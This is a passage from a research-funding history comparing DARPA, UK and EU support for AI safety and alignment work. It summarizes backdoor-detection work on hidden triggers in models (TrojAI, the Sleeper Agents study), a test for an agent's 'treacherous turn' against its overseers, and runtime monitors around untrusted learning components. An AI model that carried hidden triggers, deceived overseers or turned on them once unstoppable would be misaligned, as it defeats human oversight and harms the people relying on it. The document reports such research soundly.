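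The program's most useful contribution to alignment was probably its work on how neural networks operate internally. ACM's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists Network Dissection among the topics of a talk on the program. This method matches individual units in a vision network to concepts people recognize. Alignment researchers later looked for similar features in language models, but they wanted to know what a model was computing, whether or not a user would find the answer helpful.

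### Keeping a learning vehicle within the rules

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was about vehicles that keep learning after delivery. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that older safety standards assume a system stops changing once it is in use. Testing alone was also too slow. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that proving a driverless car safe by road tests would take 11 billion miles and 500 years.

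The program combined mathematical proofs made during design with monitors that check the vehicle in operation. Neema's example was an unmanned ship that must follow another vessel while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. The ship learns to recognize other vessels and anticipate their moves. A monitor checks whether conditions still resemble the training data and can intervene if the ship is about to break a rule.

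Neema gave illustrative targets for each phase. By the end, monitors were to use no more than 10 percent of the system's resources, down from 50 percent in the first phase. The number of physical trials needed was to fall to between 10 and 100, a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000.

This work covered two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", dangerous exploration and unfamiliar conditions. Surrounding an untrusted learning component with a trusted monitor also resembles later proposals for controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, although the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The program did not address where the rules come from. Sailors had already written the collision rules, so the teams only had to make the ship obey them, but no comparable set of rules exists for alignment.

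### Defending classifiers against attack

GARD dealt with inputs designed to fool AI systems. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defenses worked against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted defenses that worked against whole classes of attacks.

DARPA judged success by measuring accuracy under four conditions: no attack, an attack with no defense, an attack with an existing defense, and an attack with the new defense.

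recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier is right 90 percent of the time, an attack cuts this to 10 percent, an old defense restores it to 30 percent and a new one restores it to 70 percent. Recovery is 60/80 = 0.75 and improvement is 60/20 = 3. Both would have met the second-phase targets for images, 0.7 and 2. The final recovery target was 0.95, which would have required 86 percent accuracy with the new defense.

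Whether a new defense can meet some of the targets depends mostly on how poorly the old defense works. The final improvement target for sound and video was 100. A new defense can reach 100 only if the old one recovers at most 1 percent of the accuracy lost to an attack, unless the new defense raises accuracy above its level without an attack.

DARPA's *GARD* lists several public tools from the program, including a testbed for comparing defenses and a set of images for testing attacks that use printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed defenses on to the Pentagon's AI office by March 2024.

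The program's link to alignment is weaker. All four figures require someone to know the right answer, as people do with a stop sign, but overseers of a system that outperforms them often won't know it. The call also ruled out work on game theory, AI strategy and models of agents as "broad problems in themselves and more appropriate to other programs". DARPA did let teams study defenses for systems with a good deal of autonomy, but every team had to work on images, plus sound or video.

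### Looking for hidden triggers

TrojAI was the program closest to alignment research. An attacker who tampers with training can make a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears. In the U.S. Army Research Office's example, a car's software reads stop signs correctly unless one has a yellow sticky note on it. Teams in the program had to write software that inspects a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains such a trigger.

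The score for each model was −ln(p) if it had a trigger and −ln(1 − p) if it did not, where p was the detector's estimated probability of a trigger. Lower scores were better. The goal at each stage was to halve the score from guessing. With equal numbers of clean and attacked models, answering 50 percent every time would score 0.693, so the goal was 0.347, which a detector would get by assigning about 71 percent to the right answer every time. In the first stage, the teams were to practice on 1,000 models and then be tested on 100 hidden ones.

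*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding triggers. The faster one looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but is much less effective on large models. The more successful one works backward to reconstruct an input that sets off the bad behavior, but needs a lot of computing power.

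Detectors often did well only on the kind of model they were built for. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from attacked ones. The testers then tested them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst did little better than chance. The sample was small, though, and a similar change in an earlier round had made little difference.

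Removing a trigger proved harder than finding one. Reese told AFCEA, a military communications association, that training a smaller model to imitate the original was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. But in the final report, Reese and colleagues say complete removal is still an unsolved problem. They also warn that the usual detection methods are obsolete for today's large language models.

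A model with a hidden trigger passes its tests and misbehaves later, as a deceptive system would. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an alignment experiment, Hubinger and others planted such triggers in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. In some cases, training the models against the bad behavior taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely. TrojAI researchers were studying nearly the same fault, though their program may not have inspired the experiment.

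TrojAI's testers even looked for what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They put an observer into a simple simulated environment and set the rewards so that an agent would earn more by turning. No agent learned this behavior on its own, though the testers could easily plant it. The result is weak evidence about more capable systems, but the work shows that a government program could study a central alignment worry as a side project.

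TrojAI mainly targeted triggers that somebody had planted. Models also learn bad shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors often wrongly flagged these as attacks. The testers studied these natural faults too, and Reese and colleagues report that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws. But TrojAI scored its detectors only on planted triggers, so flagging an unplanted fault, the main subject of alignment research, counted as a false alarm. The program did little or no work on agents built from language models, or on models with more than seven billion parameters.

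### Why the programs stopped short of alignment

Three of the programs had obvious government users: the analyst or drone operator, the navy, and agencies that get AI models from outside suppliers. GARD is a partial exception because DARPA called it basic research and excluded attacks on military systems, but an enemy who fools a machine is still plainly a defense problem. An alignment failure may involve no enemy, only designers who gave the system the wrong goal, so a manager would have had to explain why this was the military's problem rather than the manufacturer's.

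Short program timelines also made alignment research harder to justify. DARPA planned each of its three programs for about four years, roughly one manager's term, while the official view was that general AI was decades away. A manager who wanted results before leaving had good reason to pick classifiers and vehicles, which already existed and had failures to study. DARPA was still making similar choices in 2022, when it called for systems that combine machine learning with logical reasoning to make AI "robust, assured" and trustworthy.

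The agencies could still adapt their programs despite the short horizon. IARPA planned TrojAI as a two-year program and extended it in 2022. After Meta released its LLaMA language models in 2023, its teams began working on those too. An NSF grant holder could also change direction, but could not add new teams and tests.

Measurement was probably the biggest obstacle. GARD's testers knew what each sign said, and TrojAI's testers knew which models had triggers because they had inserted them. Testers had no known answers to check against for a system that hides its aims or does work too difficult to judge.

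### An alignment program in 2018

Suppose that a DARPA manager in 2018 had proposed a four-year program to make learning systems pursue their operators' intended goals, even when the operators can't check all the work. The manager might have answered the Heilmeier questions like this:

| Question | Possible answer in 2018 | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What are you trying to do? | Stop AI systems from earning high scores in ways their operators don't want. | Strong |
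| How is it done today, and what are the limits? | Engineers fix the scoring rule after each failure. They will miss loopholes that a more capable system finds. | Strong |
| What is new, and why will it work? | Systems learn goals from people's comparisons. This works on small robot tasks but may fail when people can't judge the results. | Fair |
| Who cares? | Eventually, anyone who delegates decisions to AI. No military unit has a system this capable yet. | Weak |
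| What are the risks? | The methods may not carry over to stronger systems, or may mainly make AI more capable. | Fair |
| How much will it cost? | $10 million to $20 million a year, similar to Explainable AI. | Strong |
| How long will it take? | Four years for test environments and first methods. Nobody knows for the whole problem. | Weak |
| What are the exams? | Midterm: find planted loopholes in simulated worlds. Final: none, since the systems of most concern don't exist. | Weak |

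The manager could have improved all three weak answers by narrowing the program. The user could be the drone operator from Explainable AI, and the goal could be drones that don't exploit errors in their mission scores. Testers would build simulated missions with hidden loopholes, much as TrojAI's testers planted triggers, and count how many each drone exploited. To test oversight, they could have novices supervise a system on a task that experts understand, then grade the final exam using the experts' answers, which the novices wouldn't see.

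A program like this would have left out the hardest cases, but it would still have been recognizably about alignment and could have fit into four years. The Heilmeier questions therefore made a general alignment program hard to justify, but not a narrow one.

### DARPA's record with distant goals

DARPA has often backed projects that looked far-fetched. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits a 2003 project, CALO, with leading to Siri and other voice assistants, and the 2004 Grand Challenge with preparing the way for self-driving cars. The agency had also funded research on telepathy, so the strangeness of alignment is a poor explanation for its absence from DARPA's programs.

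The Grand Challenge's goal was distant only in that no vehicle finished the 2004 desert race. Anyone could see how far each vehicle had gone, and the army had an obvious use for driverless trucks. Telepathy research is a better counterexample because it had no working method and no reason to expect one. Its military purpose was still easy to state, since an enemy might develop telepathy first.

Both agencies knew about long-term AI safety, since their staff had helped write the 2016 federal plan, but alignment lacked a manager willing to build a program around it. It is unclear whether any manager proposed one and was refused or nobody tried. If nobody tried, hiring one interested manager might have been enough to change the outcome. That would not have been enough at the NSF, where an officer's new program would still have depended on review panels.

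## What UK public funders supported before the AI Safety Institute

By 2016 Britain had three university centers that studied the risks of advanced AI: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge. Private donors and charities paid for nearly everything the centers did, while UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and its research councils spent their AI money on other subjects.

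### Who paid for the Oxford and Cambridge centers

FHI began in 2005 with a small part of technology writer James Martin's gift of over £70 million to Oxford, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The later FHI sums in the table come from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers. The Cambridge sums come from the university's submission to the 2021 national assessment of research.

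| Center | Source | Kind of money | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | Private gift, through the university | £2.5 million | 2006–2014 |
| FHI | Amlin, an insurer | Company | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| FHI | Individual donors | Private | £0.76 million | Before 2016 |
| FHI | Future of Life Institute | Private nonprofit | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Private foundation | £14.9 million | 2017–2018 |
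| FHI | European Research Council | Public, European | €2 million | After 2014 |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Charity | £3.1 million | 2015–2023 |
| CSER | Isaac Newton Trust | Charity | £0.67 million | 2018–2023 |
| CSER | Other donors | Philanthropy | £4.8 million | To about 2020 |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | Charity | £10 million | 2016–2026 |
| CFI | Other research funding | Not specified | About £2 million | To about 2020 |

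The private and charitable money comes to about £39 million, and no row is a grant from a UK research council, though some council money may be missing. Sandberg divides FHI's income up to 2016 between the Martin School (60 percent), Amlin (20 percent) and private donors (20 percent), but also says the institute's first major project, on human enhancement, was EU-funded. If that breakdown omits a European grant, it could also omit a small British one. The unspecified £2 million at CFI may also include public money.

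The total also overstates what the centers spent on AI. FHI also worked on biosecurity and population ethics, and CSER on climate and biological risks. FHI never spent much of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, £13.3 million in 2018, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then froze hiring.

Before the large private grants, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to win academic grants. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid CSER's first costs, and its first grant application went to the European Research Council, as *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* reports. The application passed two rounds but presumably failed in the last, since Cambridge lists no such grant.

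CSER continued to depend on private money. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked the center's funders for 2019 to 2024, naming only charities, companies and private donors. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant that paid for a new director from July 2023, a post CSER could not otherwise have filled.

The charities accepted openly speculative aims. When it announced the Leverhulme grant, the University of Cambridge (2015) wrote that machines might match human intelligence within the century and then far exceed it. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which summarizes CSER's first Templeton grant, warns that AI might take the power to do catastrophic harm "out of our hands altogether". UKRI's descriptions of its own AI programs contain no similar statements.

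### What UKRI's AI programs were for

The main programs before the AI Safety Institute appear in UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme*:

| Program | Budget | Date | Stated aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctoral training centers, first round | £100 million for 16 centers | 2018 | Train PhD students in AI |
| Turing AI Fellowships | £46 million for 30 fellows | 2019–2021 | Keep leading AI researchers in Britain and attract more |
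| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | £33.7 million | 2020 | Make autonomous systems safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and trusted |
| Doctoral training centers, second round | £117 million for 12 centers | Call 2022, awards 2023 | Train about 900 more students |
| Responsible AI UK | £30.7 million | 2023 | Build a research network for responsible and trustworthy AI |

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems was the largest of these programmes on safety in the broad sense before 2023. It was led by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which covers computer science. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* describes a plan to spend £11.7 million on a central hub and £3 million on each of seven research groups. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) lists only six groups. In February 2021, EPSRC (2021) offered up to £3 million for up to four smaller projects on responsibility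 for autonomous systems, so it probably divided the seventh group's money among them.

The program defined its subject broadly enough to include alignment. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines autonomous systems as technologies that learn, adapt and make decisions "with little or no human control". But the program aimed to get people to use such systems. Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to 'address key challenges'* reports that UKRI wanted to remove barriers that keep society from "trusting and using" them, and gives robots that help elderly people as an example. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* says that systems must "function as expected for their purpose", which takes the purpose as given, as NIST's definitions do.

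If safety is defined broadly, Britain's funding compares well with that of the United States. Spread over four years, £33.7 million is about £8 million a year, or roughly $10 million. That is close to what the NSF probably spent each year on dedicated trustworthy-AI programs before 2023, and UKRI's total budget was about the same size as the NSF's.

The doctoral centers, which received about £6 million each on average, followed a similar pattern. One of the first sixteen, run by King's College London and Imperial College London, was for safe and trusted AI. It focused on symbolic methods, in which a system reasons from explicit rules and models that people can inspect. These methods make it possible to prove some things about how a system will behave, but they are hard to apply to large neural networks, and most alignment researchers expected the most capable systems to be of that kind.

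The 2022 call made "responsible and trustworthy AI" one of several priorities, along with health, the environment, agriculture, defense and the creative industries. It asked for research on AI that is secure, safe and reliable, and that people "can investigate if they fail". An alignment group could have applied under that wording, especially one working on interpretability. The winners included a center in safe AI systems at the University of York. The university lists £8.05 million from EPSRC for the center, about 7 percent of the round. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*, the York team already had a charity-funded program on the safety of autonomous systems. Public money therefore followed charitable money into AI safety at York, though in the broad sense of the term.

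EPSRC is one of the main funders of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, which opened in 2015. The institute's best-known work on safety before 2023 was a 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety for the public sector, which treated safety as a matter of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. The institute also ran workshops with CSER and the government's defense laboratory on propaganda and information campaigns, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*. These workshops came out of a report on malicious uses of AI, so they dealt with people misusing AI rather than AI pursuing the wrong goals.

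Program budgets leave out projects that researchers proposed themselves. UKRI publishes the titles and abstracts of funded projects in its Gateway to Research database, but a keyword search there would be a poor measure of alignment work. "Alignment" is a common word in optics and genetics, "AI safety" would bring up projects on factory robots, and both searches would miss alignment work under other names. The database also omits rejected proposals and the general funding that universities divide up themselves. The program records can therefore show that UKRI had no dedicated alignment program, but not that it funded no alignment research.

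### Why the centers did not fit the councils' programs

Each UK research council covers a group of disciplines. UKRI says researchers can propose AI projects to EPSRC at any time, and that the projects can involve other disciplines if most of the research is in engineering or the physical sciences. A computer scientist's project on reward hacking would have easily met this condition.

The existential-risk centers were in a harder position. FHI belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, and CSER started in a Cambridge center for the humanities. A project that was one-third machine learning, one-third philosophy and one-third politics would have failed EPSRC's test. The natural funder was the Arts and Humanities Research Council, whose reviewers would probably have known less about machine learning.

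Inexperience with the councils does not explain the lack of grants, at least at Cambridge. The departments behind CSER and CFI raised charitable money for work on the future of AI, but they also won about £1 million from the arts council for a history of the scientific instrument trade. Between 2014 and 2018, 43.5 percent of the philosophy faculty's applications to all funders succeeded, compared with about a quarter at the NSF's computing directorate.

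Rules on who could lead a project may have excluded some researchers. In a call on responsible and trustworthy AI, UKRI required applicants to hold a post equivalent to lecturer or above, a contract that outlasted the project, or a senior fellowship. The University of Oxford's *AI* lists eight people for FHI's research on AI, of whom only Bostrom and Allan Dafoe were professors. The other six were research fellows, who might have qualified if their contracts were long enough or Oxford treated their posts as equivalent to a lectureship.

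Strategic programs such as Trustworthy Autonomous Systems had fewer disciplinary barriers, and EPSRC required applicants for its grants on responsibility to involve the social sciences, arts or humanities. But UKRI chose the subjects before anyone could apply, and changing them took years. For the second round of doctoral centers, UKRI published the call in 2022 and chose the winners in 2023. The first students arrived in 2024, and York's funding runs to September 2032, so a priority left out in 2022 had little chance of getting into these centers for a decade.

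Researchers also helped set these subjects. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems began as a proposal from researchers to EPSRC's "Big Ideas" process, so alignment researchers could in principle have proposed a program too. They would have needed support from a sizable group of British academics, and robotics had far more potential supporters. UKRI also consulted more than 300 organizations for a review of AI in 2019. The resulting vision has five aims, none of them about the risks of advanced AI: capability, capacity, benefits to society, adventurous research, and connections between researchers.

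Bostrom had told a House of Lords committee about those risks in October 2017. According to the University of Oxford, the committee recommended that research councils require AI researchers to show awareness of how their work might be misused. This would have added a condition to every AI grant but provided no money for studying the problem.

### How public universities helped, and how they hindered

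Britain's research councils pay for particular university projects. Each university also receives a separate block grant for research, which it can spend largely as it likes, so it can use public money to house a center that no council has chosen to fund. In England, the size of this grant depends mainly on the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which panels grade each university's research.

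Cambridge first gave CSER room in a space for new projects, then moved both centers to two floors in the middle of the city, with room for more than 40 people. The university's fundraising office helped them find donors. Huw Price, a philosophy professor, led the successful Templeton, Leverhulme and Newton Trust applications, and the faculty released project leaders from some of their other duties. The block grant also includes a supplement for universities that win research money from charities, which often don't pay a project's full overheads. The Leverhulme grant presumably counted toward this supplement.

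The universities in turn used the centers' work to earn public money through the 2021 research assessment. Case studies of a university's influence outside academia made up a quarter of the result. Oxford entered one on FHI's research, titled "AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance". Cambridge entered case studies on both of its centers, and over half of the submission that included them received the top grade, according to the University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021*. Oxford claimed, among other achievements, that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund work on AI risk, to which the foundation had committed about $115 million since 2015.

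The case that Britain supported the field indirectly is therefore serious, but it depends heavily on Cambridge. From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and Sandberg calls the institute's last years a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, getting it into FHI's account took as much work as reading and writing 308 emails. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions. Oxford submitted FHI's work for assessment the same year.

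Block funding also came too late to start a new center. The panels graded finished research. The 2021 assessment covered work going back to 2013, and its results could not affect budgets until 2022. The money then went to the university, which did not have to pass it on to the center that had earned it. A new center needed someone else to pay its researchers for the first several years, and in all three cases a private donor or a charity did so.

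Block funding also did not involve a public decision that AI risk was important, since it would have supported a center for medieval music on the same terms. The evidence suggests that British science funders mostly did not recognize the expertise they had at Oxford and Cambridge. That expertise was useful to the government once it wanted a program. Shahar Avin of CSER led the AI Safety Institute's first grants program, with UKRI and the Turing Institute as partners, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

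In the councils' partial defense, much of the centers' work was philosophy, forecasting and policy, so a council that wanted to fund technical alignment research would not have found a large British group ready to do it. But FHI had hired technical safety researchers from 2011, and one of them, Stuart Armstrong, wrote a 2016 paper with a DeepMind researcher on AI systems that don't learn to resist interruption, a topic Bostrom had called "shovel ready" that year. A few EPSRC grants could have built on this work for much less than the cost of a single doctoral center.

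## What the European Research Council and EU programs supported

FHI's one large public grant came from the European Research Council (ERC) rather than a British funder. The ERC lets researchers choose their own subjects. Much of the EU's other research money has been distributed through Horizon 2020 (2014–2020) and its successor, Horizon Europe, for which the European Commission sets topics in advance and groups of universities and companies from several countries compete to work on them. The ERC is formally part of both programs but selects its projects separately. British universities could compete for both kinds of funding on equal terms until the end of 2020.

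### Two ways to apply

Applicants to the European Research Council (ERC) have to choose a review panel. The council's *ERC Advanced Grant Panel 2022* (2023) lists 27 panels, including 11 in the physical sciences and engineering and seven in the social sciences and humanities. Advanced Grants are for established researchers, who should have done at least ten years of groundbreaking work, according to CORDIS's *ERC receives over 2,000 applications for Advanced Grants*. Starting Grants are for younger researchers.

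The ERC's panels follow disciplines, so none was for AI safety. But applicants could name a second panel and explain why the project needed both, according to *ERC Advanced Grant 2014* (2014), a guide for applicants from the Viennese university BOKU. A project that combined machine learning with philosophy was therefore easier to propose to the ERC than to Britain's EPSRC.

Success rates for Advanced Grants varied considerably from round to round. The figures below come from Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015), the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2015* and a later Research Professional News projection.

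| Round | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Social sciences and humanities only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 2,287 | 190 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| 2015 | 1,953 | 277 | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| 2021 (projected) | 1,735 | about 250 | 14.4% | – |

These odds were worse than the one in four at the NSF's computing directorate, but the grants were bigger. The 190 winners of 2014 shared €445 million, or about €2.3 million each, roughly five times a typical NSF computing award. Rejection also carried a heavier penalty. In the 2014 round, applicants who received the better of the two failing grades had to wait a year before reapplying, and those who received the worse grade had to wait two. The waiting periods gave applicants a reason to submit a safe idea first.

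An ERC grant took about a year from application to the start of the project. In the 2014 round, applicants were still writing their proposals in October 2014, the ERC announced the winners in June 2015, and Bostrom's project started that October.

On the Horizon route, Commission officials first write a topic into a work program, and researchers then assemble a consortium to fit it. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02* (2024) lists dates of April 18 to September 18 for a 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI, which gave researchers five months to find partners and write the proposal. The whole call covered four topics and was worth €72.5 million. Success rates depend heavily on the topic, and one written for a network of dozens of institutions can fund very few proposals.

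### The grant to Nick Bostrom

The ERC did fund the field, but only a little. According to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), Bostrom won an Advanced Grant for a project called UnPrEDICT. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a page that republishes CORDIS data, gives the amount as €2,066,976 and the dates as October 2015 to September 2020. The last progress report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, runs to March 2021, so the project evidently got an extra six months.

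Bostrom wanted to improve on the precautionary principle, which here means holding back from a possibly catastrophic technology until scientists have resolved the uncertainty. One problem is that the necessary research can itself be dangerous, as when virologists make a pathogen more transmissible to learn how it might spread. Another is that many decisions depend less on the remaining science than on ethics, such as what people owe to future generations.

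According to CORDIS, the plan had three steps. The team would use voting theory to reach decisions when moral views conflict. It would add methods for dealing with ignorance about facts, including the problem of "anthropic shadow". People can't observe a past catastrophe that would have prevented their existence, so such events may look rarer in the historical record than they are. Finally, the team would work through three cases: geoengineering, biotechnology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and machine intelligence. By the last report, the team had replaced the geoengineering case with one on handling dangerous information.

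CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications from the project. Four are plainly about AI:

- Bostrom on the strategic effects of openness in AI development
- Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on policy for superintelligent AI
- Eric Drexler's report on general intelligence as a collection of AI services
- a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits with the public

Two more papers are close to AI safety research. Nate Soares of MIRI co-wrote one, on decision theory. The other is about the balance between attack and defense, and the progress report links it to AI development. Most of the other papers are about biological risks or human extinction. The project also held a workshop on the value alignment of advanced AI.

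If spending was proportional to publications, work on AI received between €0.6 million and €0.9 million. The entire grant was about €0.4 million a year, equal to six or seven percent of what the explicit safety field spent in 2016. The ERC did fund AI safety in the narrow sense, but it paid mainly for philosophy and policy. Only Drexler's report and the decision theory paper have much to do with how an advanced system would be built or would reason.

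Bostrom's route through the ERC was also unusual. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2014 results* (2015) shows that he won through a social-science panel, SH3. Of its two other winners that year, one studied pedestrian and bicycle traffic and the other studied complex families. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Seumas Miller won through a different panel, SH5. The official title of Bostrom's project refers to "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", but Oxford's announcement has "Ethical" in place of "Environmental". SH3 covered environmental research, so the official wording may have been chosen to fit the panel, much as the Berkeley team wrote about warehouses for a robotics program. Either way, the award is weak evidence of how a panel of computer scientists would have treated an alignment proposal.

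### Awards for proving that AI systems behave

The ERC's computer science awards funded safety in the broad sense. The award with the most ambitious stated goal was Marta Kwiatkowska's second Advanced Grant, at Oxford. Opendata, web and dolomites lists it at €2,417,890 for 2019 to 2024. The University of Oxford described the aim as "provably robust 'strong' artificial intelligence", meaning AI that seeks to match human intelligence. Evidently, mentioning human-level AI to the ERC in 2018 did not disqualify an applicant.

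Much of her team's work was closer to present systems. According to CORDIS's *From FUnction-based TO MOdel-based automated probabilistic reasoning for DEep Learning*, the team developed algorithms that compute guarantees against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a neural network. The team also modeled people and robots as players in a game, accounting for trust and people's goals, and had volunteers play a trust game against a custom bot. The game models overlap with value learning, but the guarantees don't, because somebody still has to write down the property to prove.

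Another Advanced Grant, WhiteMech, funds research on machines that program themselves. The project aims to keep these machines within safe bounds as their environment changes, and to let people fully analyze and oversee their behavior. This is close to the 2016 US federal plan, in which the government sought ways to monitor self-modifying software. However, WhiteMech's machines adjust their behavior to reach "desired goals", so this project also takes the goals as given.

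According to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen at work*, Nils Jansen won €1.5 million in 2022 to make reinforcement learning safer. The project, described in CORDIS's *Verification mechanisms for reinforcement learning*, would reduce a complicated environment to a simpler model containing only what matters for correctness, then use that model to guide safe exploration. Safe exploration is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

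Proofs of this kind may not extend to the systems that worry alignment researchers most. According to the CORDIS description of a 2023 award, *Optimising the transparency and precision of deep neural networks' decision-making*, verification "currently only scales to medium-sized" networks.

The grants to Bostrom, Kwiatkowska and Jansen total about €6 million, or 0.3 percent of the €2 billion that the European Research Council counts as spending on AI research between 2007 and 2022. These grants are only examples, so the share for safety, broadly defined, must be higher. For comparison, ERA Portal Austria's *New report highlights ERC funding on AI research* (2024) reports 238 AI projects on health and 219 on climate, energy and other green subjects.

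### Three networks and the AI Act

The Horizon projects closest to AI safety research were large networks. Two of them, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, ran from September 2020 to August 2024 under a call for networks of AI research centers.

HumanE-AI-Net cost €12.1 million, of which the EU paid €12.0 million, according to CORDIS's *Establishing new era in human-AI collaboration* (2025). CORDIS's project description gives the goal as AI that can "understand" people, behave appropriately in complex social settings and reflect European values. The German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft reported 53 partners, including Airbus and SAP. An equal split would have given each partner about €57,000 a year, perhaps enough for one junior researcher. By comparison, Kwiatkowska's grant was worth about €480,000 a year, nearly all of it for one university. A network could connect people already working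 on a subject, but it was a poor way to build a new research group.

TAILOR tried to combine machine learning with logical reasoning and optimization. DFKI's *TAILOR* lists safety among the project's concerns, along with explainability, fairness, privacy and sustainability. The project's budget was probably similar to HumanE-AI-Net's, since both came from the same call. The partners hoped to make Europe "the global role-model for responsible AI", according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR*.

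The third network, ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), began in September 2022 with 26 founding members. It had a budget of €7.4 million, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. CISPA, the German research center that coordinates ELSA, reports that the Commission extended it by a year to August 2026.

ELSA also shows most clearly how regulation shaped the research. The Commission's text for the topic, CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, took its main headings from the EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, and the winning team organized its work under the same headings:

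| Expert group, 2019 | Horizon topic, 2021 | ELSA's "grand challenge" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical robustness and safety | The same words, with standard ways to measure robustness | Robustness guarantees and certification |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures | Private and robust collaborative learning |
| Human agency and oversight | The same words, with explanations that help people detect and prevent harm | Human-in-the-loop decision making |

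The Commission also wanted the work to contribute to standards and certification and to comply with AI regulation. It was then preparing the AI Act, whose draft sorted uses of AI by the harm they could cause. Regulators needed to know how to certify a medical device or a border-control system, so they had an obvious use for research on robustness and privacy. But the draft had no separate category for systems that pursued the wrong goal.

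Teams also had to reach level 4 or 5 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological readiness by the end of the project, meaning that their technology worked in a laboratory or in realistic test conditions. A method for catching loopholes in a robot's reward could reach that level in four years, but a proof about how a much more capable system would respond to correction could not, because there would be no such system to test it on.

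The Commission left room for other subjects by describing its list of topics as "not limited to" those named. ELSA used some of that room to include a case study on large language models in its research agenda, *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), written within a year of ChatGPT's release. But none of the research headings under the agenda's three grand challenges is about systems that pursue unintended goals. The agenda does mention "the need to align with ethical principles", but in context this means respecting human rights and the law. According to Angelov's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA)* (2026), the network had produced more than 200 publications by 2026, so it was productive at the work the Commission had requested.

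### Which route suited alignment better

Open-ended funding probably suited alignment research better, mainly because the Commission did not have to choose the subject first. Bostrom's team could write about superintelligence, replace one case study with another, and publish a paper on why alien civilizations might be dormant. A Horizon consortium that proposed work that far from its call's topic would have had trouble winning a grant.

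The advantage was smaller for technical researchers early in their careers. They needed a long research record to compete for Advanced Grants, and few people in alignment had one because the field was so young. They could apply for Starting Grants, but they still had to persuade a disciplinary panel.

Topic-led funding did more for safety in the broad sense. HumanE-AI-Net and ELSA alone received about €19 million, three times the total for the three ERC grants above. The European Innovation Council, an EU funder of risky new technology, also supported work closer to alignment. Its *VALAWAI* describes a project on making AI systems act "in alignment with human values" and credits the council with making work on that scale possible. According to DeepSync's *VALAWAI*, the project's tools are for social media, robotics and medicine, and one of its two foundations is an architecture for consciousness.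 This work is closer to giving machines a moral sense than to controlling systems more capable than their designers, but it is nearer to alignment than anything in ELSA's three main challenges.

There were too few awards to show whether ERC panels were biased. At success rates between 6.5 and 14.2 percent, seven to 15 applicants would be expected to win about one award if the panels treated them like everyone else. Only two applications from the existential-risk centers are on public record, a successful one from Bostrom and an unsuccessful one from CSER. That record is no sign of hostility, but successful applicants are far more likely to publicize the result.

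Explicit support has since become easier to find. In February 2026, three researchers in Germany announced alignment funding from the British government (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, 2026). The ERC's 2025 Starting Grants included a project in Israel on fail-safes and kill switches for AI with human-level abilities (CORDIS, *Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence*).

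## What computing power a public grant could buy

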